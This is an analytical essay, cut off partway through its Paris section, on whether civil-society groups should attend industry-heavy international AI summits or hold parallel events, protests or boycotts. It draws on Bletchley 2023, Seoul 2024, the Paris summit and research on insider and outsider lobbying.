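# Should civil-society groups attend industry-heavy AI summits or boycott them for parallel events?

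## How the AI summits work and what a group can do about them

Since 2023 governments have held a series of international summits on artificial intelligence (AI). Ministers, heads of government and the heads of companies that build AI attend. Civil society means organisations that are neither government nor business, here mostly charities, rights groups, campaigns, think tanks and trade unions. These groups have had fewer places and less influence at the summits, and they disagree about how to respond. Some attend and argue inside, while others hold their own meetings, demonstrate outside or refuse to come. Many were never invited, so a group's absence is not always a boycott.

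### The series so far

The United Kingdom hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. It focused on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. *After the Summit* (Hawes and Hall, 2023) identifies two main results: a new UK AI Safety Institute and the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks agreed by 28 countries, including China, and the European Union.

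South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other developers, including the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI, voluntarily committed there to adopt safety frameworks for their frontier systems. China's government did not sign the Seoul Declaration, though it signed again in Paris, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. France widened the programme for the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists five workstreams for that summit, one on safety and security and the others on public goods, the labour market, culture and global governance.

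India planned the fourth summit for 16–20 February 2026 in New Delhi, and it ran a day longer. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations initially signed the New Delhi Declaration. The next summit is in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027.

Nothing that governments or companies have signed at these summits binds them. A draft of the New Delhi text, which the Council of the EU published, offers "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles". Such texts can still influence policy elsewhere. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on commitments from earlier summits, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025). So a group that gets a sentence into a summit declaration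 has made a modest gain.

### Who decides

Each summit's host draws up the guest list and sets the agenda, and countries come forward to host by an ad hoc process, according to Velasco and colleagues, thirty authors who include staff of Google DeepMind and of several research and campaign groups. Their proposed remedy would not do much for civil society. They suggested a core track on the governance of advanced AI and a broader track on AI in the public interest. The core track would include leading AI countries and the major AI companies, perhaps as observers, but not civil society. In a July update, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found that the series still relied on informal structures, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat.

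The way the summits are organised mainly creates a planning problem for outside groups. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) points out that Switzerland only confirmed its turn as host during the New Delhi summit. Groups therefore learn late whom to lobby and where to send people, and no standard procedure exists for feeding their views into the outcome. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the Swiss government had already settled the strategic direction for the Geneva summit, put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge, and planned a budget of nearly six million francs.

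By contrast, the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, brought all 193 member states together with companies, academics and civil society, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

### How Britain filled the room at Bletchley

Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who helped plan the Bletchley summit, announced about a month beforehand that there would be "around 100 attendees". UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) reported that he gave two reasons, the small venue and the wish for a tightly focused meeting. The only companies attending would be those building the most powerful models, which Clifford presented as a way to scrutinise them. The test for everyone else was vaguer. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) promised places to a small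 number of countries, academics, companies and civil-society representatives "who have already done thinking in this area".

Groups without a place at the summit could speak to the government beforehand. The UK government's summary of its pre-summit engagement (2023) reports 24 events, with ministers at most of them and partners such as the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK. Participants raised bias, disinformation and job losses. But the government had fixed its five objectives for the summit before it invited these views, and the summary repeats that the summit would concentrate on frontier risks.

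Academia and civil society together outnumbered industry on the UK government's list of confirmed attendees (2023), which went online on the eve of the summit. The list names 120 organisations: 27 governments, seven multilateral bodies, 40 organisations from industry and related fields, and 46 under the heading "Academia and civil society".

The heading covers more than civil society, however. Seventeen of the 46 are universities or parts of universities. Others are national academies, research institutes or public bodies, such as the British state research funder ARIA, and one, Cohere for AI, was the research arm of a company on the industry list. That leaves about eighteen civil-society organisations in the usual sense, though a few are hard to classify. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Mozilla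 Foundation work largely on rights and present harms. The Center for AI Safety, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Future of Life Institute are closer to the summit's focus on extreme risks. Large think tanks such as Brookings, Carnegie and RAND make up much of the rest. No trade union appears. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 34 technology companies, so companies outnumbered civil-society groups by nearly two to one.

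Groups outside the summit objected in an open letter. Hawes and Hall thought the summit was a success in many ways, but found it hard to disagree with the complaint that human-rights organisations were missing.

### What a group can do

Seven courses are open in principle, and they differ in what they require of the host.

| Course | What the group does | What it needs from the host |
|---|---|---|
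| Inside engagement | Accepts a place and argues its case at the summit | An invitation |
| Official side event | Runs its own meeting as part of the summit programme | Accreditation |
| Parallel event | Holds an independent meeting at the same time, to widen the discussion | Nothing |
| Counter-summit | Holds an independent meeting in open opposition to the summit | Nothing |
| Protest | Demonstrates against the summit or its policies | Nothing, unless it happens inside |
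| Boycott | Refuses, as a protest, an invitation that it has or could have had | An invitation, or a real prospect of one |
| Conditional attendance | Agrees to come only if the host meets a demand, such as a speaking place | An invitation, and a host who wants the group there |

A group with no prospect of an invitation can hold a parallel event, join a counter-summit or protest, but it cannot boycott the summit or bargain over its attendance.

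Groups that engage from inside a summit usually begin months before it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, drafted a declaration and an agenda for the Bletchley summit and offered them to the organisers in September 2023. The Partnership on AI, in *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026), promised regular calls to prepare advice for the Swiss hosts and said it would track whether signatories kept their earlier pledges. The nearest recent model for a counter-summit comes from outside the AI summit series. Critics of the G7, a group of rich democracies, met in Geneva in June 2026 to discuss AI and inequality, according to Swissinfo's *Geneva G7 counter-summit debates perils of AI* (2026).

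A group can combine most of these options. Hickok and colleagues held an official side event in New Delhi for more than 400 people, and about six weeks later published a sharp criticism of the summit that had accredited them. A group can also attend the summit and speak at a parallel event on the same day. One organisation cannot both attend and boycott the same summit, but a coalition can send some members while others refuse to go.

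### Reasons to go and reasons not to

The case for attending is that ministers from dozens of countries are in one building, away from their usual gatekeepers. If civil society stays home, those ministers will hear about AI mostly from the people who sell it. Attending may also give a group some influence on what governments sign. Rietig (2015) linked influence in climate negotiations partly to personal networks among government delegates and to becoming an insider with access to the negotiating text.

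But a summit pass seldom brings that kind of access. Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox" in which hosts increasingly invite civil society to speak on panels but largely exclude it from setting the agenda and making decisions. In New Delhi, the organisers did not admit civil society on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives. This exclusion is a strong reason to doubt that attending will help a group change the summit text. It matters less for the other reasons to go, since a conversation with a minister can help later, when a national government is drafting a law.

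Supporters of a boycott worry most that attending lends a summit legitimacy. A host can cite its guest list as evidence that it has listened, and the UK government did call its pre-summit dialogue "truly inclusive". The best reply is that one absence rarely harms a host, because it has many other organisations to choose from and can invite a milder one. To be effective, a boycott therefore needs either a group that the host cannot easily replace or enough groups refusing together that journalists notice.

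A more ordinary objection, and perhaps a stronger one for small organisations, is that attending takes too much time and money. Each new host brings new contacts, a new agenda and more travel, all at short notice. But running a parallel event or a counter-summit can easily take more staff time than attending. A group saves time and money only if it drops the summit altogether and works on something else, such as domestic legislation.

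Another fear is that groups that attend will soften their demands to keep being invited. Velasco and colleagues similarly warn that a steering committee achieves little if its non-governmental members are "merely token participants". What Hickok and colleagues did after the New Delhi summit is a counterexample, but it is only one case, and self-censorship is hard to observe. In a 2026 essay, the AI Now Institute, which was on the list for the Bletchley summit, was still weighing whether to engage.

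### What lobbying research and Copenhagen add

Political scientists have studied this choice for decades. In 1978, Wyn Grant of the University of Warwick distinguished insider groups, which government accepts as legitimate and consults regularly, from outsider groups, which cannot get that status or do not want it. Grant later separated "outsiders by necessity" from "ideological outsiders", which is close to the difference between a group that a summit host left out and one that boycotts.

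Later work makes insider status look less valuable than it sounds. *Interest Groups and Public Policy*, a study of British policymaking, distinguishes consultation from bargaining and negotiation, and finds that relatively few groups have privileged status while many more have less influential positions. The 24 events before Bletchley look like consultation. Grant's review of the debate, *Pressure Politics* (2004), held that the insider/outsider distinction kept some validity and that big business still had traditional insider influence. Grant's *Pressure Groups* (2005) explored the argument that outsiders can set the political agenda, and noted growing cooperation between the National Farmers' Union, a classic insider, and the protest group Farmers for Action.

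This research mostly concerns a single national government, where groups gain insider status by dealing repeatedly with the same officials. The AI summits change hosts, so a group that earned the British organisers' trust in 2023 had to start again with the French and then with the Indians. The long-term benefit of good behaviour, which is a large part of the reason to be an insider, is therefore probably smaller at the summits.

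The 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen is a closer comparison, and the standard example for the claim that protest outside can reduce access inside. Civil-society observers had come to expect fairly open access to UN climate talks, but they lost much of it in Copenhagen. The sociologist Dana Fisher, in *COP-15 in Copenhagen* (2010), blamed a surge in registrations, poor planning by the Danish organisers and the UN climate secretariat, and a "merging of movements", in which climate-justice activists brought their protest tactics to the negotiations. Fisher thought an online call to storm the conference centre had contributed to the decision to limit access.

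McGregor (2011), in *Disenfranchisement of Countries and Civil Society at COP-15 in Copenhagen*, disagreed. McGregor, who attended as a civil-society representative, attributed the restrictions to a fire limit of 15,000 people and the security needs of 120 visiting leaders. In McGregor's account, the insiders and the protesters helped each other. Demonstrators backed the small island state of Tuvalu inside the building while lobbyists pressed delegates, and 112 countries, though not the United States, China, India or the EU, endorsed the campaigners' target for atmospheric carbon dioxide. When the organisers cut passes for non-governmental observers to 300 for the last two days, friendly governments put campaigners on their own delegations. McGregor estimates that more than 2,500 people may have got in that way.

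Both accounts could be partly right. A fire limit explains why the organisers had to cut numbers, but not whom they removed. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American policy group with an observer at the talks, reported that guards escorted all the representatives of Friends of the Earth International from the building after flash protests inside. Greenpeace and WWF, by contrast, had people on China's official delegation. Some groups seem to have lost their access because they protested, while others with better government connections kept theirs. But even they had no hand in the final Copenhagen Accord, which a few heads of government settled among themselves.

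The Copenhagen organisers had to answer for restricting observers because admitting them was an established practice. AI summits have no such practice, so a host can leave a troublesome group off the next list without giving a reason. This makes disruption inside the venue riskier for a group that wants to come back. Joining a friendly government's delegation might work at an AI summit too, particularly for a group with good contacts in a smaller country.

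## Bletchley 2023: the open letter, the invited groups and the AI Fringe

### The open letter

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling the summit "a missed opportunity". Three British bodies coordinated the letter: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 unions with 5.5 million members; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; and Open Rights Group, which defends privacy and free expression online.

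The letter's numerical strength came mostly from unions. According to the TUC, the signatories included the main American, European and international union confederations, and Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* also lists British unions such as Unite, Unison and Prospect. The human-rights groups Amnesty International, Liberty, Article 19, Privacy International and Access Now signed, as did Consumers International, the Open Data Institute, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute, academics and members of the House of Lords.

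Some reports made the list of signatories look more official than it was. The British Safety Council included the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. But the coordinators' own release, Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, lists only "individuals associated to" the institute. The institute had a place at the summit and had helped the government consult beforehand, so its signature would have meant that one of the government's partners was publicly criticising the event.

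The signatories complained that the summit had "marginalised" the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that the involvement of civil society was "selective and limited". They also objected that the summit dwelt on remote existential risks from frontier systems, which "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules" had built. They listed harms that people already suffer, such as dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling for loans, biometric surveillance and discredited forms of predictive policing. They wanted the communities most exposed to such harms to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in the work that followed.

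The signatories were asking to be included. They did not ask anyone to decline an invitation, and few of them had been invited; no trade union was on the guest list. AI Now signed the letter and attended the summit two days later. Mozilla also signed, and the Mozilla Foundation was on the guest list.

With two days to go, the letter could hardly have changed who got in, but it did attract press coverage. *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023) lists 49 items, including a Financial Times exclusive and coverage on the BBC's main evening television news. Not all of them are substantial, and the letter's website drew only about 4,600 visitors.

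Most of the government's answer was already public. Clifford had defended the choice of companies almost a month earlier, denying that the government was trying to "pull up the drawbridge", UKTN reported. In a speech on 26 October, Sunak said people need not lose sleep over existential risks now, but the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if they came about, according to Computer Weekly. He also said Britain would not rush to regulate, because the government could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand.

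The day after the letter appeared, the UK government updated its account of the pre-summit consultation. It acknowledged that places were limited and said it had welcomed discussion of AI's "broadest possible impacts". It added that its new AI Safety Institute would look at social harms such as bias and disinformation as well as extreme risks. This partly addressed the complaint about the agenda, but the government answered the complaint about exclusion by offering consultation instead of a place at the summit.

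The agenda had already widened slightly before the letter. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, said in PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit* that the original proposal focused heavily on existential risk and biosecurity, and that the government added risks such as misinformation after feedback over the summer. If he is right, comments made months ahead did more to shape the agenda than a well-publicised protest in the final week.

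### What the invited groups did

On the summit's first day, twelve of the civil-society participants issued a joint statement, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). The signatories were five individual researchers and seven organisations, including AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Among the groups concerned with extreme risks, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience signed, but the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute did not.

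The twelve shared the letter's view of the agenda but were much more specific about remedies. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws first, then pass new ones. The new laws should require independent testing of AI systems at every stage of development and use, give people a means of redress, settle who is liable when things go wrong, and let regulators impose sanctions. The twelve rejected voluntary measures because companies could not be allowed to "assign and mark their own homework". They said that research meant to inform policy had to be independent of industry, and that researchers had to study AI where people use it as well as in the laboratory. They also admitted that they were "a limited few" who could not speak for everyone AI affects, and asked governments to include more voices, particularly from outside the Global North.

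Amba Kak, the executive director of AI Now, addressed government leaders and company executives on the second day. The speech, which AI Now published as *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023), was entirely about the concentration of power in a few companies. Kak said that people at the summit assumed larger models would be more capable. But these models, Kak argued, need more chips, cloud computing and data, which a handful of firms control, with Nvidia holding a near monopoly on the chips and Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominating the cloud. Kak concluded that each increase in scale makes everyone else more dependent on the same few suppliers, which is bad for innovation and democracy and leaves the financial system with single points of failure.

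Kak told the audience that there were "woefully few" civil-society voices in the room, and hoped that the next summits would be "designed to contest, rather than reinforce, concentration of power". Sunak had just announced an agreement under which companies would let governments test new models before release. Kak argued that a voluntary consensus of this kind would stay fragile until lawmakers wrote it into national law.

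Attending the summit alongside executives and ministers does not seem to have softened AI Now's criticism. In press comments that the institute republished, Kak described "a complete industry capture of this conversation". If AI Now had boycotted the summit, it could still have said this to journalists, but Kak could not have said it to the executives and ministers there.

### Did the insiders have any influence?

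Writing in the Deccan Herald in 2026, Jeni Tennison, the executive director of Connected by Data, still considered Bletchley "undoubtedly an exclusive affair". But Tennison now thought no other summit had come as close to concrete government commitments with tangible requirements on technology companies, or to bringing AI's advocates face to face with their critics. Few civil-society groups were inside, Tennison wrote, but their influence "was visible in the chair's summary of discussions".

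This deserves some weight because Tennison credited the groups that attended, even though Connected by Data had helped lead the complaint from outside. But Tennison was writing just after the New Delhi summit, which disappointed many campaigners and may have made Bletchley look better. The requirements on companies were also voluntary.

The UK government published its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) on 2 November, a day after the communiqué. The summary is the host's own account of the discussions, so the other participants did not have to agree to every line.

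| What the twelve signatories asked for | What the chair's summary contains |
|---|---|
| Binding rules instead of voluntary measures | "Multiple participants" suggested putting voluntary commitments on a legal or regulatory footing "in due course" |
| Independent testing at every stage, required by law | An agreement on state-led testing before release, with no legal duty; suggestions of testing during training and in use |
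| Action on existing harms | A call to tackle them with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks, largely by reference to work in other forums |
| Study of AI in the settings where people use it | A remark that some risks depend on context, so testing should continue after deployment |
| Research independent of industry | Support for "independent evaluation", but no safeguards against company influence |
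| Enforcement of existing law, redress, liability and sanctions | Nothing |
| A wider range of voices | General support for inclusion, but no promise of places |

Most of the signatories' subjects appear there, but most of their remedies are missing or weaker. The closest match is the suggestion about legal footing, which is in a list of eight "more ambitious policies" that the participants put off to later summits. The same list includes the idea that developers might have to prove a model safe before deploying it. Kak wrote something similar that day, though people worried about extreme risks had their own reasons to want such a rule.

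It is harder to show that the insiders put these points into the text, because the summary rarely attributes points to anyone and other people were making the same ones. The government had announced its AI Safety Institute the week before, so some state testing was already planned. The EU was then negotiating a binding AI law. Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, had spoken about present harms the day before Kak did, and Kak quoted her.

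Market concentration is a better test, because it was Kak's whole subject and an awkward one for the companies present. The summary mentions it in only part of one sentence, in a passage on skills and infrastructure, where it says that participants discussed "the risks of market concentration and the potential challenges of monopolisation". Even that mention may not be due to Kak, because people at the pre-summit meetings had already told the government that it should address the risks of monopoly power. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which summarises the second day's roundtables, does not mention the subject.

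Tennison is therefore right that the insiders' concerns appear in the summary, but the text does not show that they appear because of the insiders. The insiders probably made a small but real gain by helping to keep present harms and legal regulation on the record at a summit meant to be about something else.

### The AI Fringe

Groups without an invitation could attend the AI Fringe, a parallel event held from 30 October to 3 November, mainly at the British Library in London. *AI Fringe* (Smith, 2023) lists a theme for each day: "AI for everyone"; the meaning of AI safety in practice; biology, culture and climate; work, law and democracy; and what should happen next. The organisers put recordings of the sessions online.

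Milltown Partners, a communications consultancy, ran the Fringe with help from the law firm Clifford Chance. Clifford Chance's *The UK AI Safety Summit and Fringe* (2023) names Google DeepMind, the British AI company Faculty, the Alan Turing Institute and the Partnership on AI among the other organisers. The AI Fringe's own report, *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, lists 24 partners. About half are companies or industry bodies, including Accenture, Barclays, Workday and techUK. The list also includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Institute for the Future of Work, Mozilla and the Open Data Institute, but no trade union. The report does not break down what each partner paid. Its civil-society chapter includes a complaint that much of the work shown at the Fringe ran on "good will", without proper support for the organisations doing it.

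So industry was involved in both events, with Google DeepMind attending Bletchley and partnering on the Fringe. The partnership does not seem to have silenced the civil-society groups, who wrote their own chapter of the report. They called for primary legislation and argued that voluntary codes of the kind discussed at the summit do not make companies put safety first. In the industry chapter, which Faculty edited, contributors called for rules developed "through close partnership with industry". They also suggested that better public understanding of AI would leave the government less reliant on one-size-fits-all regulation. Both groups wanted more attention to AI's present effects, though the industry contributors wanted it partly because public worry slows adoption.

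The Fringe widened the debate. Its fourth day alone covered the future of work, bias and the law, safety cultures, and information and democracy, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *AI Fringe Day 4* (2023). Senior officials from Britain's competition, communications, financial and data-protection regulators spoke on a panel the same day, according to the DRCF (2023), the forum in which the four regulators cooperate. A group that mainly wants existing law enforced may have found these officials a better audience than the heads of government at Bletchley.

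It is less clear whether the Fringe also served as a substitute for access. It gave excluded groups a platform but no route into the summit's discussions. The chair's summary cites the government's own consultation as evidence of breadth and does not mention the Fringe, although a host could use such an event to claim that everyone had been heard. The Fringe's organisers later found it "encouraging" that the government's 2024 response on AI regulation reflected some of the issues they had discussed, such as bias, privacy and skills. But these were common concerns, and the government had run a separate public consultation on that policy.

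The AI and Society Forum, a more critical gathering, took place alongside the Fringe on 31 October at the Wellcome Collection. All three coordinators of the open letter were due to speak. Freeguard, in *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?*, describes a workshop there in which Connected by Data asked people to design their own agenda for Bletchley. They started with twelve governance challenges from a parliamentary committee, and the organisers and participants added their own. The five themes that won the participants' vote were all additions: people power, equity, democracy, regulatory capture and economic growth.

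The groups then imagined the results they wanted. One proposed a treaty on regulatory standards, another proposed a government framework on AI and human rights, and a third wanted computing power to become a basic utility. The session lasted 45 minutes, so the ideas were too undeveloped for any host to use as an agenda. They do show that the workshop's participants mostly wanted to talk about who controls AI, while the summit's programme was mostly about what the most powerful models might do.

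### The People's Panel on AI

Connected by Data also tried to include people who belonged to no organisation. For the People's Panel on AI, the Sortition Foundation, which recruits members of the public by lottery, selected 12 people from across England (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI*), and eleven took part. The Mozilla Foundation and two Cambridge University programmes paid for the panel, and the consultancy Hopkins Van Mil led the discussions. The project took six weeks from design to delivery, according to Connected by Data (2024).

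The members spent four days at and around the Fringe. They attended sessions, questioned experts, tried out generative AI tools and followed the news from Bletchley, and between these they deliberated as a group. On 3 November they presented seven recommendations, which Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, sets out:

1. a global governing body for AI that includes citizens, impartial experts and governments, with the Global South involved;
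2. a British system of governance with citizens "at the heart of decision making", in which experts, civil society and industry supply the evidence;
3. efforts to raise awareness of AI's risks and opportunities across society, from schools to workplaces;
4. a safe transition to working alongside AI, perhaps with a training fund that employers pay into;
5. a continuing national conversation on AI, including keeping the panel going;
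6. inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs;
7. transparency at all times, for instance through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models that investigators could open when something goes wrong.

Davies (2023) reports in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* that the members also drew red lines against AI increasing inequality or replacing people in critical roles such as judges and jurors.

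The panel reported the day after the summit closed, so it cannot have influenced the summit. Its later influence is difficult to trace. People from techUK, Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Google responded to the recommendations at the presentation. Two panel members opened techUK's Digital Ethics Summit that December, and one of them spoke at a regional schools conference in January, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024). The members had asked for the panel to continue, and they kept meeting online every month. Connected by Data had not planned for this and promised its support only until the end of March 2024.

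The Ada Lovelace Institute paid for an independent evaluation, but it also sat on the panel's advisory group and was a partner in the Fringe, so it was not a disinterested funder. Connected by Data used the evaluation in a briefing urging organisers of future summits to run similar panels. It also wrote that the panel was "still having a ripple effect" on policy discussions, but the follow-up it describes consists of talks, meetings and publications, with no example of a policy that changed.

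Eleven people are too few to show what the public thinks, even if they are chosen at random. If nine of them had backed a measure, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for public support would run from about 48 to 98 per cent. The organisers also chose much of what the members heard, and Connected by Data already believed that citizens should have more say over AI, so the panel's agreement is not very surprising. The exercise does show that people with little knowledge of AI on Monday could question experts and produce usable recommendations by Friday.

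The members' requests only partly matched the open letter. They wanted to hear more about current harms, especially from social media, and about the power that technologists hold. But they also asked for practical safety systems to deal with AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction, which was much closer to the government's agenda at Bletchley.

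## Seoul 2024 and Paris 2025: protests, side events and a counter-summit

### Seoul: a smaller summit with fewer places

The Seoul summit was smaller than Bletchley, and civil society made up a smaller share of it. The UK government's participant list, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), names 20 governments, three multilateral organisations, 18 companies and related bodies, and nine organisations under "Academia and civil society". Four of the nine are universities or research institutes. The other five are the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, Concordia AI, the Future of Life Institute and Humane Intelligence. As at Bletchley, no trade union was listed. Academia and civil society had slightly outnumbered industry at Bletchley, but in Seoul industry had twice as many organisations.

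The summit's format partly explains this. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from a Washington think tank, describes a partly online "mini summit" that ran alongside a second conference with mostly the same participants. But the format does not explain which groups the hosts chose. The day before the opening, the lawyers' association Minbyun and five other Korean groups issued the *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit* (2024). It welcomed the summit's aim but complained that organisations critical of the government's AI policies "were not even invited". The participants list supports this, since its only Korean entries outside government and industry are two universities. The six groups also objected that the official notice did not properly disclose who was taking part. They wanted international rules to come from a forum open to every country, and called the existing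 one "an elite club of a few developed countries".

This was awkward for a summit with inclusion among its themes. The Seoul Declaration committed governments to "actively" include a wide range of stakeholders, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* (2024). Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which did have a place at the summit, told the magazine that the shortage of unions and civil-society groups at Bletchley had "not necessarily been remedied". He saw the same problem in the new state-backed AI safety institutes, whose leaders had had little contact with civil society.

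Campaigners were happier with the agenda, though for different reasons. Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, who helped coordinate the 2023 open letter, was pleased that discussion had widened to include more known harms. Ima Bello of the Future of Life Institute praised the summits as the only international forum where AI safety dominates the agenda.

The AI Fringe, which lasted five days in 2023, returned to London for half a day in 2024. It took place on 5 June (Smith, 2024, *AI Fringe 2024*), two weeks after the Seoul summit closed and too late to affect what governments agreed there. One panel covered the past year's progress in AI safety, and the other covered the obstacles to trustworthy AI.

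Resham Kotecha of the Open Data Institute (2024), a British body that promotes trustworthy uses of data, told the Fringe that Bletchley had not included enough voices. For civil society's views to count, Kotecha said, "the onus is still on external partners to convene as a group". That is a lot to ask of small organisations. The institute had answered a consultation about every three weeks for ten months of the previous year, while competing with much bigger company teams for politicians' attention. Kotecha wanted the British government to fund independent organisations, and hoped the French would centre their summit on data quality, standards for checking AI systems and means of redress.

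### PauseAI's protests

PauseAI is a volunteer movement that wants to stop the development of the most powerful AI systems until people know how to keep them safe. It has protested around the summits since the first one but, unusually for a protest group, wants them to happen. PauseAI's *Why we need AI Safety Summits* argues that companies and countries are racing, so none of them will stop alone. A pause therefore requires an international treaty, and governments have to meet to negotiate one. The group's precedents are the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, and the Stockholm Convention of 2001 on toxic chemicals. Both are binding, unlike anything the AI summits have produced.

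PauseAI also suggests that it helped to bring about the Bletchley summit. It says its primary goal is to persuade one government to hold such a meeting, and that the UK announced the summit "just 5 weeks after the first PauseAI protest". The five-week figure is wrong. The announcement came 15 days after what the group calls its first public action, a demonstration outside Microsoft's Brussels office on 23 May 2023, where PauseAI (2023) did ask governments, "and the EU, specifically", to organise a summit on AI risk. Even the earliest protest on PauseAI's list, at Google DeepMind in London from 19 May, began less than three weeks before the announcement.

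The shorter gap makes the coincidence more striking, but it also makes influence less likely because officials had very little time to react. There are better explanations. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the press release of 7 June, cites talks among the G7 leaders, Rishi Sunak's meeting with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and a warning from dozens of experts the week before. It does not mention protests, though this proves little because governments rarely credit demonstrators. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) adds a political motive, Sunak's wish to put Britain at the front of international work on AI risk. Dragos Tudorache, who was steering the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, said in ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023)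 that Sunak only began sounding the alarm in earnest after an open letter that March from 1,000 technology figures. Well-known scientists and executives who shared PauseAI's fears probably influenced the decision to host the summit much more than a few volunteers in Brussels did.

After Britain announced the summit, PauseAI turned to what the summit should decide. The group and its allies planned protests in seven cities in six countries for 21 October 2023, and Campaign for AI Safety (2023) later reported that they took place. *New Pause AI demand for moratorium* (Foot, 2023) previewed the London protest in Parliament Square, which was to call for a "global moratorium".

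On 1 November the protesters went to Bletchley Park itself. Islington Tribune's *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…* (2023) describes placards reading "Don't race if you don't know how to steer" and dozens of police, some on horses and bikes, around the edge of the park. In its notice for the day, PauseAI (2023) called the summit a "golden opportunity", and its director, Joep Meindertsma, was "glad the UK is spearheading AI safety". The group asked the guests to put safety ahead of economic growth, but did not ask any of them to stay away. The summit organiser Matt Clifford had already ruled out the group's main demand, saying a pause would be premature.

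PauseAI demonstrated on 13 May 2024, before the Seoul summit, to persuade ministers to attend and to open negotiations on a treaty. By its account, some were not planning to go. TIME's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024) reported protests in thirteen countries, but only about 20 people outside the technology ministry in London.

PauseAI had further objections to the Paris summit. France had dropped the word "safety" from the title and made safety part of one theme among five. PauseAI also disliked the choice of Anne Bouverot to lead the summit, because she had dismissed "alarmist discourse" and compared fears about AI with those about the Y2K computer bug. PauseAI's *Next International Protest* (2025) listed 18 places for demonstrations between 7 and 11 February, from Paris and New York to Kinshasa and N'Djaména. The group demanded a summit focused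 on safety, as well as global treaties and international bodies to enforce them. A petition that Vinje (2025) circulated for PauseAI asked for the same focus at future summits. The French branch also planned its own conference for the eve of the summit. These efforts had no visible effect on the outcome. A leaked draft of the summit statement showed very little progress on safety regulation, according to Westminster Extra's *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI* (2025).

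The largest protest in the series targeted AI companies rather than a summit. On 28 February 2026, a week after the New Delhi summit ended, PauseAI marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta to ask their chief executives to back a pause publicly. PauseAI (2026) put the turnout at more than 300. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* (2026) gives about 300 at the peak, and reports that Pull the Plug, the other main organiser, counted 500 over the day. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen.

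Pull the Plug campaigns against the harms of existing AI products and wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Its supporters and PauseAI's would once have taken opposite sides in the argument over Bletchley's agenda, but they could march on company offices together without agreeing on what governments should discuss. Illustrators worried about their work marched with people worried about extinction, and both could support a demand to slow down.

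### Paris: three ways to respond

Each of the five themes in France's broader programme had its own envoy, and the organisers promised to be "as inclusive as possible". The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) announced that non-governmental organisations and artists would attend alongside heads of government and companies, and some civil-society groups took part in the core discussions beforehand.

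#### Working with the organisers

A consultation before the summit drew submissions from more than 11,000 citizens and expert organisations, according to *Global AI Governance* (2025) by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique. The think tank called this unprecedented for an AI summit. Respondents asked for stronger governance with a role for many kinds of participant, clear standards for auditing AI systems, and the use of AI on concrete problems where it has proven value.

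The think tank took part in the official summit about as fully as a group of its size could. Its president, Samuel Le Goff, attended the official gathering at the Grand Palais on 10 February. The next morning, the think tank and six partners, including The Future Society, Wikimedia France and Connected by Data, held an official side event at a law firm. Connected by Data, which had helped lead the complaint from outside Bletchley, was now co-hosting an event on the official programme.

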